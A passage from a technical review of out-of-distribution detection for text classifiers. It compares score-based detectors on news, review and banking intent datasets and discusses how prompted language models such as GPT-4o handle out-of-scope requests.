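- **ReAct** caps every value in the embedding at a fixed limit and then computes the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, set the limit so that 90% of the values on ID data fall below it, because they had found that unfamiliar images often produce a few very large values.
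- **DICE** computes the energy score from only some of the output layer's weights. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, keep the weights that contribute most to the logits on ID data and set the rest to zero.
- **KL-Matching** averages the classifier's probabilities over ID texts of each class to form one template per class. A new text's score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between its own probabilities and the closest template. The method comes from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.
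- **GradNorm** measures how strongly the output weights would change if training pushed the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expect a larger change for ID inputs.
- **ViM** adds one extra logit, for "none of the classes", which grows with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of variation in the ID data. The score is the softmax probability of that extra logit.

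Two of these have short formulas that help to explain the results. For an embedding $h$ and class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, GradNorm works out to

$$
S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x)=\lVert h(x)\rVert_1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,p_k-\frac{1}{K}\right|
$$

which is the size of the embedding multiplied by how unevenly the classifier spreads its probability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, show that their score ranks inputs in the same order as

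$$
\alpha\, r(x)-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}
$$

where $r(x)$ is the length of the leftover part of the embedding and a larger result means a less familiar input. The constant $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a common scale. If the leftover part has an average length of 2 on training texts and the largest logit averages 8, then $\alpha$ is 4. A text with a leftover length of 3 gets an extra logit of 12, which outweighs ordinary logits of around 8. The second term is the energy score, so ViM is the energy score plus information that the logits largely lose.

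### Sorting the test sets by intuition

The main in-distribution data are HuffPost headlines from the News Category Dataset. Baran and colleagues merged the dataset's most similar classes, reducing the total from 42 to 17. They trained on the seven largest and withheld the other ten. Merging should avoid the overlap between "Wellness" and "Healthy Living" that occurs in the HuffPost split used by Arora and colleagues.

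They then grouped the OOD texts by how similar they seem to a person. The ID headlines average ten words.

| Group | OOD text | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | headlines from the ten withheld classes | 10 |
| | Twitter posts on six topics | 30 |
| Far-OOD | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 10 |
| | Yelp (business reviews) | 133 |
| | IMDB (film reviews) | 231 |
| Distinct-OOD | texts in languages other than English | 19 |
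| | headlines made of randomly mixed words | 10 |

Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over the five runs. The mixed-word headlines come later.

| Detector | Withheld classes | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.742 / 82.3% | 0.748 / 77.3% | 0.842 / 61.3% | 0.953 / 21.5% | 0.966 / 19.6% | 0.951 / 29.3% |
| Energy | 0.776 / 75.2% | 0.848 / 55.7% | 0.926 / 35.8% | 0.986 / 7.1% | 0.996 / 2.4% | 0.987 / 7.6% |
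| ReAct | 0.775 / 75.3% | 0.845 / 55.3% | 0.924 / 35.6% | 0.986 / 7.0% | 0.996 / 2.2% | 0.987 / 7.6% |
| GradNorm | 0.772 / 75.9% | 0.818 / 65.1% | 0.908 / 44.0% | 0.978 / 11.2% | 0.990 / 5.7% | 0.978 / 12.9% |
| KL-Matching | 0.629 / 85.8% | 0.540 / 85.4% | 0.677 / 76.4% | 0.889 / 30.2% | 0.925 / 33.8% | 0.867 / 55.7% |
| DICE | 0.582 / 95.2% | 0.609 / 99.9% | 0.609 / 99.9% | 0.844 / 99.4% | 0.766 / 100.0% | 0.693 / 100.0% |
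| KNN | 0.801 / 73.9% | 0.929 / 34.4% | 0.964 / 22.1% | 0.995 / 2.2% | 0.998 / 0.2% | 0.996 / 1.4% |
| ViM | 0.799 / 71.5% | 0.892 / 57.8% | 0.960 / 23.7% | 0.929 / 63.3% | 0.906 / 86.5% | 0.981 / 13.2% |

### Two settings under one "near" label

The "Near-OOD" group combines same-domain shift (the withheld headlines) with near-domain shift (the tweets), and the results for the two differ widely.

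KNN accepts 73.9% of the withheld headlines and 34.4% of the tweets. A single "near" figure would not describe either dataset well. Weighting the two datasets equally would give 54%. Weighting every text equally would give 71%, because the test contains about 15 times as many withheld headlines as tweets.

The choice of detector also matters much more on the tweets than on the withheld headlines. Replacing MSP with KNN lowers FPR95 by 43 percentage points on the tweets but by only eight on the headlines. ViM's FPR95 is slightly lower than KNN's on the headlines but 23 points higher on the tweets.

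The small number of tweets also inflates AUPR-IN. Baran and colleagues report 0.909 for KL-Matching on Twitter, but a random detector would score 0.926.

### Long reviews and foreign languages

Yelp and IMDB reviews are easy for most of the detectors, partly because they are much longer than headlines. SST-2 sentences are about as long as headlines, and KNN accepts 22.1% of them, compared with 0.2% of the IMDB reviews. Baran and colleagues also suspect that length explains why SST-2 was the hardest of the three.

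ViM fails on the IMDB reviews, where the other detectors do best. It accepts 86.5% of the reviews despite an AUROC of 0.906, because the 5% of headlines it scores as least familiar score even lower than most reviews. The energy score alone accepts only 2.4% of the reviews, so the other term in ViM's formula, the size of the leftover part of the embedding, must cause the failure. Either this part is no larger for reviews than for headlines, or its size varies so much among headlines that the threshold becomes too loose. Baran and colleagues warn that ViM may be unreliable when a model trained on short texts is given long ones.

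Foreign-language text was meant to be the most distant kind, but the reason given, that RoBERTa had never seen its tokens, overstates the difference. RoBERTa's tokeniser can split any text into pieces from its fixed vocabulary. KNN accepts 1.4% of the foreign texts, slightly above its rate for the English-language IMDB reviews, and MSP accepts 29.3%. So a classifier trained to assign only English news labels can be fairly confident about a sentence in another language. An operator mainly concerned about foreign text would do better to run a language identifier first.

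Results vary widely between training runs on some of these sets. MSP's FPR95 on IMDB averages 19.6% with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so a single run could have made MSP look nearly perfect or quite poor. KNN's standard deviation on the same set is 0.1 points.

### Headlines with their words mixed up

Baran and colleagues made the scrambled headlines by pooling all the words in a news category and drawing words from the pool at random to form new headlines of the original lengths. A scrambled headline therefore has vocabulary typical of its category but no grammar, and its words come from many different stories.

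Scrambled headlines from the seven training classes are the hardest test in the first set of experiments. KNN does best, with an AUROC of 0.676 and an FPR95 of 85.7%. MSP has an AUROC of 0.590, and KL-Matching is at chance with 0.506. The KNN threshold is set to accept 95% of real ID headlines, so scrambling them, which destroys all grammar and coherence, lowers the acceptance rate by only about nine percentage points.

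Baran and colleagues conclude that language models tend to behave like a bag of words in text classification. The result supports this for fine-tuned topic classifiers. Words such as "senator" and "vote" are usually enough to recognise a political headline, so RoBERTa can learn the task with little use of word order. This fits the loss of word-order information that Chen and colleagues measured during fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether a detector that uses the pre-trained embeddings would also classify scrambled headlines as in-distribution.

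The detectors are somewhat sensitive to structure, however. When Baran and colleagues scrambled the headlines of the *withheld* classes, KNN's FPR95 fell from 73.9% to 56.1%. A real headline from a withheld class may resemble a particular story in a training class, whereas a random mixture of words from that class probably resembles none. The scrambling mixed words across headlines, which changed both their order and which words occur together, so the test can't separate the two effects. Shuffling the words within each headline would isolate word order.

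### Withheld classes that are easy to detect

In a second set of experiments, Baran and colleagues used the computer, sports and politics groups of 20 Newsgroups, each with four or five subjects. They trained a classifier on the subjects of one group at a time and used the other two groups as OOD data. They left out the miscellaneous group to avoid possible leakage, presumably because its for-sale posts advertise things such as computers.

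All the texts come from the same collection of newsgroup posts, so this is still same-domain shift. Detection is much easier than with the withheld news classes, though. Over the six combinations, ViM has AUROCs of 0.973 to 0.986 and FPR95s of 6.0% to 16.2%. KNN has slightly lower AUROCs, from 0.953 to 0.976. Even MSP reaches 0.898 to 0.957, compared with 0.742 on the withheld headlines.

The posts average more than 200 words, so some of the improvement over ten-word headlines may come from length. A different split of the same posts suggests that length is not the full explanation. When Jelenić and colleagues withheld every second subject, the AUROC of MSP was only 0.695. In the dataset's usual order, their split separates baseball from hockey and PC hardware from Mac hardware. Their classifier also had twice as many classes, which tends to lower confidence on ID posts, but the gap of at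 least 0.2 fits the idea that withheld classes are hard to detect mainly when they are close to the training classes.

A high same-domain score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the withheld classes. For a support system, detecting a new kind of billing question is more like separating baseball from hockey than separating politics from computers.

### Pairs of review datasets

For background shift, Baran and colleagues paired IMDB, Yelp and SST-2 as Arora and colleagues did. Each cell again gives AUROC, then FPR95.

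| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.853 / 65.6% | 0.843 / 68.5% | 0.978 / 12.5% | 0.973 / 14.0% |
| | Yelp | 0.760 / 92.3% | 0.749 / 92.8% | 0.975 / 15.1% | 0.984 / 8.2% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.916 / 58.4% | 0.915 / 58.6% | 0.985 / 3.8% | 0.990 / 2.4% |
| | IMDB | 0.795 / 83.7% | 0.792 / 83.5% | 0.847 / 74.9% | 0.886 / 62.4% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.832 / 77.7% | 0.827 / 79.6% | 0.872 / 88.3% | 0.839 / 79.0% |
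| | Yelp | 0.757 / 84.5% | 0.750 / 85.8% | 0.878 / 81.0% | 0.801 / 82.2% |

MSP and the energy score accept more than half of the OOD texts in every pair. KNN has a higher AUROC than both on all six pairs, and Baran and colleagues, who treat AUROC as their main measure, call KNN the more stable choice. But by FPR95, KNN works well on only three pairs and accepts at least 74.9% of the OOD texts on the others. With SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as OOD data, it accepts more than MSP does.

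KNN's good results may also depend on details of training. On IMDB against SST-2, its FPR95 is 12.5% here, but Uppaal and colleagues measured 74.1% after ten epochs of fine-tuning. MSP's results also vary between studies. From SST-2 to Yelp, its AUROC is 0.757 here, while Jelenić and colleagues measured 0.543.

GradNorm, which beat MSP on topics, does worse than MSP on all six review pairs. With two classes, the second factor in its formula equals $2S_{\text{MSP}}(x)-1$, which ranks texts exactly as MSP does. The lower AUROC must therefore come from the first factor, the size of the embedding, which either adds noise or tends to be larger for out-of-distribution texts.

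KL-Matching has the strangest results. On IMDB against Yelp, its AUROC is 0.320, far below chance, yet its FPR95 is 92.3%, the same as MSP's. The two methods' FPR95 figures differ by at most 0.3 percentage points on all six pairs. The templates can explain both facts. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives its chosen label an average probability of 95%, so each template is 95% to 5%. A text that gets 99.9% then has a divergence of 0.046 from the template, while one that gets 90% has a divergence of only 0.021, so KL-Matching treats the less certain text as more familiar. This disrupts the ranking among confident texts, which lowers AUROC. FPR95 depends instead on the least confident ID texts, where KL-Matching and MSP agree.

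The method was designed for classifiers with hundreds of similar classes. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains that such a classifier often divides its probability among several classes even for a familiar input. A template records that usual division. A classifier with two to seven fairly distinct classes rarely divides its probability this way, so a template usually has no such division to record.

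### Settings taken from images

In their original image tests, ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95 on a large image classifier from 58.4% to 31.4%, and DICE lowered it to 34.8%. On text, ReAct always changes the energy score's AUROC by less than 0.01. DICE accepts at least 95% of the OOD texts in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which is no better than random scoring.

A likely reason for ReAct's result is the range of values in the embedding. The image networks remove negative values just before the output layer, and unfamiliar images then tend to produce large positive spikes, which ReAct caps. RoBERTa's embeddings contain both negative and positive values and may lack such spikes.

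DICE may have failed partly because its settings weren't tuned for text. Sun and Li chose the share of weights to drop by a validation procedure, whereas Baran and colleagues lacked the computing time to search for settings. A wrong setting can greatly reduce a detector's performance. When Sun, Guo and Li lowered ReAct's cap from the 90th to the 10th percentile in their image tests, AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.576. The text results show that DICE fails with borrowed settings, but they are weaker evidence that the idea can't work on text.

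### Later rankings

Two benchmarks support the choice of KNN. *TAD-Bench* (2025) compared anomaly detectors on six text datasets, using embeddings from three OpenAI models. KNN and INNE, which also uses nearest neighbours, were the two best detectors with all three models. *Text-ADBench* (2025) combined language-model embeddings with eight datasets, and KNN had the best average, though no detector was best on every dataset. More elaborate neural detectors had no advantage over simple ones. Both benchmarks test anomaly detection without a topic classifier, so they don't compare these detectors with MSP or the energy score.

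A library benchmark, pytorch-ood's *Newsgroups 20*, includes those scores. It uses a GRU, an older neural network that reads a text one word at a time, with 20 Newsgroups as ID data and three other datasets as OOD data. KL-Matching (AUROC 0.802) again scores below MSP (0.805). But the energy score (0.884) scores higher than ViM (0.842), so ViM's strength on newsgroup posts does not carry over to a different model and more distant OOD text. The benchmark does not include KNN.

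The ranking also does not hold for images. In *MahaVar* (2026), MSP beats KNN and ViM on the two image sets closest to the training data. On one of them, the AUROCs are 0.785 for MSP, 0.779 for KL-Matching, 0.750 for KNN and 0.709 for ViM. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly finds that no method is best on all datasets in OpenOOD, a large set of image benchmarks, and that results depend on the model that supplies the embeddings.

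The test also used only seven ID datasets, all in English. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) introduced a benchmark with more than 186 pairs of datasets in English, French, Spanish and German, and up to 150 classes. Earlier detectors tended to do worse on it than in smaller tests. French text can be the ID data in such a benchmark, so treating every unfamiliar language as OOD does not improve a detector's score.

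Some newer systems have no classifier to add a detector to. To run ReAct and ViM on embeddings from Qwen3, a recent family of language models, *Trust The Typical* (2026) first trained a small classifier to tell ID texts from synthetic background text, then used that classifier's weights and logits. ReAct then scores how clearly a text differs from the synthetic background, so its result depends on how the background was generated as well as on the ID data.

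## Intent classifiers: unsupported requests from inside and outside the domain

Same-domain shift is routine for customer-service assistants. A bank's assistant sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as paying a bill or changing a PIN, and then acts on the result. Customers don't know the list, so some make requests that the assistant can't handle and has to refuse.

### How CLINC150 got its out-of-scope queries

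*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to test whether classifiers refuse unsupported requests. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests for 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains, including banking, travel and small talk. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Each worker's requests all went into the same set, so a classifier could not gain from having seen that worker's phrasing in training.

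Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries are mistakes, where a worker tried to write a request for one of the intents but produced something that matched none. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and other sources, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Two that passed this check are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

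BERT, with a threshold on its top probability, classified 96.2% of the supported requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope queries. The choice of threshold partly explains this gap. Larson and colleagues picked the threshold with the best validation score, and that score treated "out of scope" as just one more intent alongside the 150 supported ones, so missing out-of-scope queries lowered it only slightly.

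### The missing ingredient

Larson and colleagues describe their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the supported ones. This is plausible for an assistant with ten domains, since a request to create a contact for mom resembles the supported request to send her a text, but it is not true for an assistant that handles only banking. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) nevertheless used the same out-of-scope queries to test classifiers on single CLINC150 domains. Its banking classifier therefore had to reject questions about sports teams, but few unsupported questions about banking.

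Some of the same researchers then criticised this kind of test. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2022), Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of the out-of-scope queries and found four related to banking and none to credit cards. They called queries from outside the domain "out-of-domain out-of-scope" (OOD-OOS). They found that the test lacked "in-domain out-of-scope" (ID-OOS) queries, such as a request for a banking service that the assistant doesn't support. "ID" here stands for in-domain, not in-distribution. ID-OOS is same-domain shift, while OOD-OOS is closest to far-domain shift, although the queries are still short requests to an assistant.

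Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on two randomly chosen CLINC150 domains, "Banking" and "Credit cards". In each, they withheld five of the 15 intents, choosing ones similar in meaning to some of the ten they kept. The withheld banking intents cover account balances, bill due dates, minimum payments, transfers and freezing an account. The supported ones include bill balances, bill payments and blocked accounts.

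*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 banking customer-service queries with 77 intents. Zhang and colleagues used it for their third test set. They withheld 27 intents at random, kept 50, and reused CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as the out-of-domain requests.

They trained five pre-trained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five or ten examples of each supported intent and no unsupported requests. A model refuses a request when its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is not above a threshold $\delta$, which they chose on development data:

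$$
\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \left[A_{\text{in}}(\delta)+R_{\text{oos}}(\delta)\right]
$$

$A_{\text{in}}$ is the share of supported requests that get the correct intent, with a refusal counted as an error, and $R_{\text{oos}}$ is the share of unsupported requests that the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold $\delta$ separately for each kind of unsupported request, on development data that contained that kind. For in-domain requests, the development data came from the same withheld intents as the test data. A deployed assistant has one threshold and no such data to tune it on, so the results for both kinds are optimistic.

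The table gives RoBERTa's results. In each cell, the first figure is for in-domain requests and the second for out-of-domain requests.

| Test set | Examples per intent | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, banking | 5 | 83.8% / 83.8% | 78.4% / 97.0% | 78.6% / 92.9% |
| | 10 | 76.6% / 89.2% | 86.4% / 95.6% | 72.7% / 95.4% |
| CLINC150, credit cards | 5 | 64.5% / 81.2% | 86.8% / 96.7% | 63.3% / 91.4% |
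| | 10 | 81.0% / 87.5% | 83.9% / 94.6% | 75.8% / 94.0% |
| BANKING77 | 5 | 43.0% / 62.1% | 83.1% / 93.9% | 46.3% / 68.7% |
| | 10 | 59.7% / 70.3% | 79.1% / 94.0% | 55.8% / 73.3% |

Recall alone understates the difference, because a stricter threshold can raise recall while lowering accuracy. On BANKING77 with five examples per intent, BERT refused 90.9% of the in-domain unsupported requests, but it classified only 25.4% of the supported ones correctly, and its precision implies that it refused about 70% of the supported ones. The sum of accuracy and recall, which the threshold was meant to maximise, is a fairer comparison. It was 8 to 33 percentage points lower for in-domain requests than for out-of-domain ones in all 30 combinations of model, test set and number of examples.

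Precision, however, can exaggerate the difference. The CLINC150 tests contain 500 supported requests, 350 in-domain unsupported requests and 1,000 out-of-domain ones. In the first row of the table, RoBERTa wrongly refused about 75 supported requests in each test, but its precision was 78.6% on the in-domain test and 92.9% on the out-of-domain test. With only 350 out-of-domain requests, the second figure would have been about 82%.

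### A lost card and a found card

One of the BANKING77 intents that Zhang and colleagues withheld covers lost or stolen cards. Casanueva and colleagues give the example "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" The intent for linking an existing card stayed in the supported set, and its example is "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" Both customers mention a lost card, but the first needs it blocked and the second wants to use it again. If the assistant mistakes the first request for the second, it may explain how to reactivate a card that a stranger has.

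Withholding an intent also removes a label that would have taken probability from the supported ones. Suppose the classifier gives the lost-card request a logit of 7 for card linking and 0 for each of the other 49 supported intents. The softmax probability of card linking is then 0.96. Had the lost-card intent been supported, with a logit of 8, card linking would have received only 0.27. A question about sports teams might get a highest logit of 2, with the rest again at 0, which gives a probability of 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the sports question but accept the lost-card request.

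Shared words might explain the classifier's confidence, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether removing them would lower it. They trained RoBERTa on all the available examples and identified the pairs of withheld and supported intents that it confused most. For each pair, they found the five most frequent words that the two intents shared, ignoring function words, and masked them in the development requests. For bill due dates and bill balances, these words were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due".

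RoBERTa still misclassified most of the confusing pairs. In one request about a due date, the words left included "what day" and "my water", and RoBERTa classified it as "bill balance" with probability 0.84. In a request about improving a credit score, little remained except the wish to "make" something "better", and RoBERTa classified it, with probability 0.86, as a request to change a credit limit.

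The masking shows that these particular words weren't the whole cause, but other words may still have contributed. "Water" still suggests a bill, and only a few of the ten supported intents concern bills. "What day" suggests a due date, but there was no label for that. The masked requests are also unlike anything in the training data, which alone should have made a good detector less confident.

More training data did not fix the overconfidence. RoBERTa assigned higher confidence to in-domain unsupported requests after training on the full data than after training on five examples per intent. Zhang and colleagues also found no promising improvement from two contrastive training methods.

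Larger models help with both kinds of request. When Cho and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT models, moving from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J raised AUROC by 0.016 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and by 0.037 on withheld BANKING77 intents. The BANKING77 gain is larger in absolute terms, though Cho and colleagues call it rather trivial. It closes 37% of the smaller model's gap to a perfect score, compared with 50% for CLINC150.

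### Random splits across ten domains

Most studies choose which intents to withhold at random instead of picking confusable ones by hand. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester randomly selects 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and removes the others from the training and validation data. Requests with the removed intents stay in the test data, where the classifier should refuse them.

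When a random split of CLINC150 withholds an intent, it often also withholds the similar intent that a classifier would confuse it with. If 38 of the 150 intents are supported and the one for bill due dates is withheld, the chance that the one for bill balances is supported is 38 in 149, or about 26%. With half of the intents supported, it is about 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead made sure that each withheld intent had a similar intent among the supported ones.

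In a single-domain test, a classifier must still distinguish an unsupported banking request from dozens of known banking intents, even when the most similar intent has also been withheld. Withholding half of BANKING77 leaves 38 or 39 banking intents. If half of CLINC150 is withheld, only about seven of the known intents concern banking, and the rest cover topics such as recipes or travel.

A comparison of CLINC150 and BANKING77 supports this. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) withheld a random half of the intents in each dataset and scored requests by their similarity to the nearest training request. With a standard fine-tuned BERT, FPR95 was 39.0% and AUROC was 0.921 on CLINC150, compared with 55.6% and 0.886 on BANKING77.

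CLINC150 and BANKING77 differ in more than their number of domains. Some BANKING77 intents partly overlap, as Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge, so a few withheld requests might reasonably belong to a supported intent. A cleaner test would compare random splits of all 150 CLINC150 intents with random splits within each of its domains, keeping the number of known intents the same.

### What recent detectors have to refuse

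Two recent detectors report high scores on withheld intents, but their test sets differ. Both papers report F1 for the unsupported class:

$$
F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}
$$

$TP$ counts the unsupported requests that the detector refuses, $FN$ the unsupported requests it accepts, and $FP$ the supported requests it refuses. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the share of requests that are unsupported. A detector that refuses 90% of unsupported requests and 10% of supported ones has an F1 of 93% when three quarters of the requests are unsupported, and 82% when one quarter are.

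*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, October 2025) combines two frozen sentence encoders and trains a small classifier on top, with "out of scope" as an extra class. The training examples for this class are questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and artificial embeddings made by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different known intents. The detector also rejects any request whose top probability is below a single threshold.

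The multi-cluster boundary method, from July 2026, needs no training of its encoder, a small model called MiniLM. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, divide the training requests for each intent into two clusters, because customers may express the same wish in quite different ways. Cluster $k$ of intent $y$ gets a radius based on the mean $\mu_{y,k}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,k}$ of its members' distances from the centre $c_{y,k}$:

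$$
r_{y,k}=\mu_{y,k}+\lambda\,\sigma_{y,k},\qquad s(x)=\min_{y,k}\frac{d(x,c_{y,k})}{r_{y,k}}
$$

The distance $d$ is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that scales each coordinate separately. The detector refuses a request when $s(x)$ is greater than 1, which means the request lies outside every cluster. If a cluster's mean distance is 10, its standard deviation is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, the radius is 12. A request at a distance of 15 has a ratio of 1.25 for that cluster. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ using some unsupported requests, so the method does use some out-of-distribution examples.

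The next table gives F1 for unsupported requests on BANKING77. DA-ADB is an older method that learns one spherical boundary for each intent. The rows for refusing everything are calculated from the composition of the test sets.

| Detector | Unsupported requests in the test | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | withheld intents | 86% | 67% | 40% |
| DA-ADB, as reported by Xu and colleagues | withheld intents | 86.6% | 79.9% | 69.4% |
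| Multi-cluster boundary | withheld intents | 94.0% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Refuse everything | withheld intents and CLINC150 queries | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| DROID | withheld intents and CLINC150 queries | 96.6% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

With 25% of the intents known, DA-ADB scores 86.6%, barely better than refusing every request. Scores fall as more intents become known, which Xu and colleagues attribute to greater overlap in meaning, but the changing mix of requests accounts for at least part of the fall.

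DROID's scores mix same-domain shift with other kinds of shift, because Rashwan and colleagues always add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test data, even when the supported intents come from BANKING77. With 75% of the intents known, only about 760 of the 1,960 unsupported requests come from withheld banking intents. If DROID caught all 1,200 CLINC150 queries and never refused a supported request, it would need to catch only 58% of the withheld banking requests to reach its F1 of 91.2%. Its F1 on those requests alone would then be 74%, not far above DA-ADB. Its actual recall on withheld intents may be much higher, but we can't tell from the combined score.

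The comparison with older methods is also doubtful. Rashwan et al. and Xu et al. report almost identical BANKING77 figures for methods such as ADB and DA-ADB, even though they use different test sets. At least one of the papers must have taken these figures from earlier work.

Much of DROID's advantage may come from one of its two encoders, which was trained further on unlabelled text. For BANKING77, the best source of this text was CLINC150. In an experiment with 25% of the intents known and fewer artificial outliers, the version trained on CLINC150 had an F1 of 94.2% on unsupported requests, compared with 86.6% for a version trained on questions about the Ubuntu operating system.

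The multi-cluster result on BANKING77 is clearer evidence about same-domain shift, since every unsupported request there comes from a withheld banking intent. However, the full system was worse than DA-ADB at sorting supported requests. With 75% of the intents known, its average F1 over those intents was 70.3%, compared with 85.9% for DA-ADB. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small language models that choose an intent after the detector accepts a request. The error rates support this explanation, because an F1 of 86.5% on unsupported requests means that the detector was wrong on at most about 8% of all requests, while the full system was wrong on 22%. A bank could therefore keep the detector and replace the models that choose the intent.

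As the share of known intents in CLINC150 rises from 25% to 75%, F1 on unsupported requests falls from 95.0% to 87.1% for the multi-cluster method and from 98.6% to 92.5% for DROID. Neither paper tests its detector on the confusable intents that Zhang and colleagues withheld by hand.

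## GPT-4o and other prompted models on withheld intents

A developer can list the intents in a large language model's prompt and ask the model to choose one, instead of training an intent classifier. The prompt also includes an option such as "fallback" for messages that fit none of the intents. The listed intents are the ID classes, so adding an OOD intent to the list makes it ID without retraining.

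Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, with 75 each. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the first app, labelled 96.8% of its requests correctly but 0% of the second app's, because it had no labels for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given only each app's list of intents and no examples, scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

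"Withheld" is therefore a weaker condition here than for a trained classifier. A withheld intent is missing from the prompt, but the model's pre-training data included text about lost bank cards and may have included the test dataset itself. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt acknowledge the latter possibility for their own tests in *Prompting for the Unknown* (2026).

Since the model usually returns only a label, the results below are OOD recall and F1 rather than AUROC. Developers also have no threshold to adjust, so they have to reword the prompt to make the model refuse more or less often.

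### Ten methods on six datasets

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three public datasets (CLINC150, BANKING77 and a finance dataset with 38 intents) and three in-house datasets from real banking, insurance and telecommunications assistants. They withheld half the intents in each dataset and averaged the results of three runs. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, it came last of 17 models.

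The baseline is a small sentence encoder with a trained classifier on top, which refuses a message when its top probability is below 0.9. The other nine methods use GPT-4o:

- **Zero-shot** prompts give only the names of the intents.
- **Few-shot** prompts add up to 10 or 45 example messages per intent.
- **Nearest-intent filtering** shortens the list to the five intents whose embeddings are closest to the message. Sali and Toraman tried it with the zero-shot prompt and both few-shot prompts.
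- **Hybrid** methods let the small classifier propose one intent. GPT-4o sees examples of that intent and answers "yes" or "no", and a "no" counts as OOD.

The hybrid has three versions, each with a different prompt. The balanced prompt favours neither answer, and the OOD-focused prompt tells GPT-4o to look for subtle differences. The contrastive prompt adds messages from the classifier's second and third choices as examples of what does not belong to the proposed intent.

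For the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, Sali and Toraman defined each intent as a "tool", a function that the model can call, and forced GPT-4o to call one of them or "fallback". This prevents a problem that Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had with an early version of ChatGPT in *Beyond the Known*. When they listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, about 8.5% of its answers were neither a listed intent nor "unknown". For example, it gave a question about prime numbers the unlisted label "math". That question was out of scope, so treating every unlisted label as a refusal would have handled it correctly.

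All figures in the next table are percentages.

| Method | BANKING77: ID F1 | OOD recall | OOD F1 | CLINC150: ID F1 | OOD recall | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold baseline | 92.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 56.0 | 70.4 |
| Zero-shot | 77.2 | 66.0 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Zero-shot, filtered | 77.2 | 58.9 | 67.0 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| 10 examples | 90.6 | 54.9 | 68.9 | 94.8 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
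| 10 examples, filtered | 90.5 | 58.6 | 71.6 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| 45 examples | 90.7 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 95.7 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| 45 examples, filtered | 90.8 | 56.4 | 70.4 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| Hybrid, balanced | 93.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| Hybrid, OOD-focused | 89.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 | 93.6 |
| Hybrid, contrastive | 93.3 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 95.7 |

One pair of baseline recall and F1 figures is slightly inconsistent. With a recall of 42.5%, F1 could be at most 59.6%, even if the baseline never refused a supported message.

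On BANKING77, giving GPT-4o 45 examples per intent instead of none made it much better at sorting supported messages but worse at rejecting unsupported ones. ID F1 rose from 77.2% to 90.7%, while OOD recall fell from 66.0% to 53.9%. Filtering the list of intents lowered OOD recall on all six datasets when GPT-4o saw only intent names, but raised it on all six when GPT-4o also saw examples. Sali and Toraman do not establish why.

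### What the sceptical prompt costs

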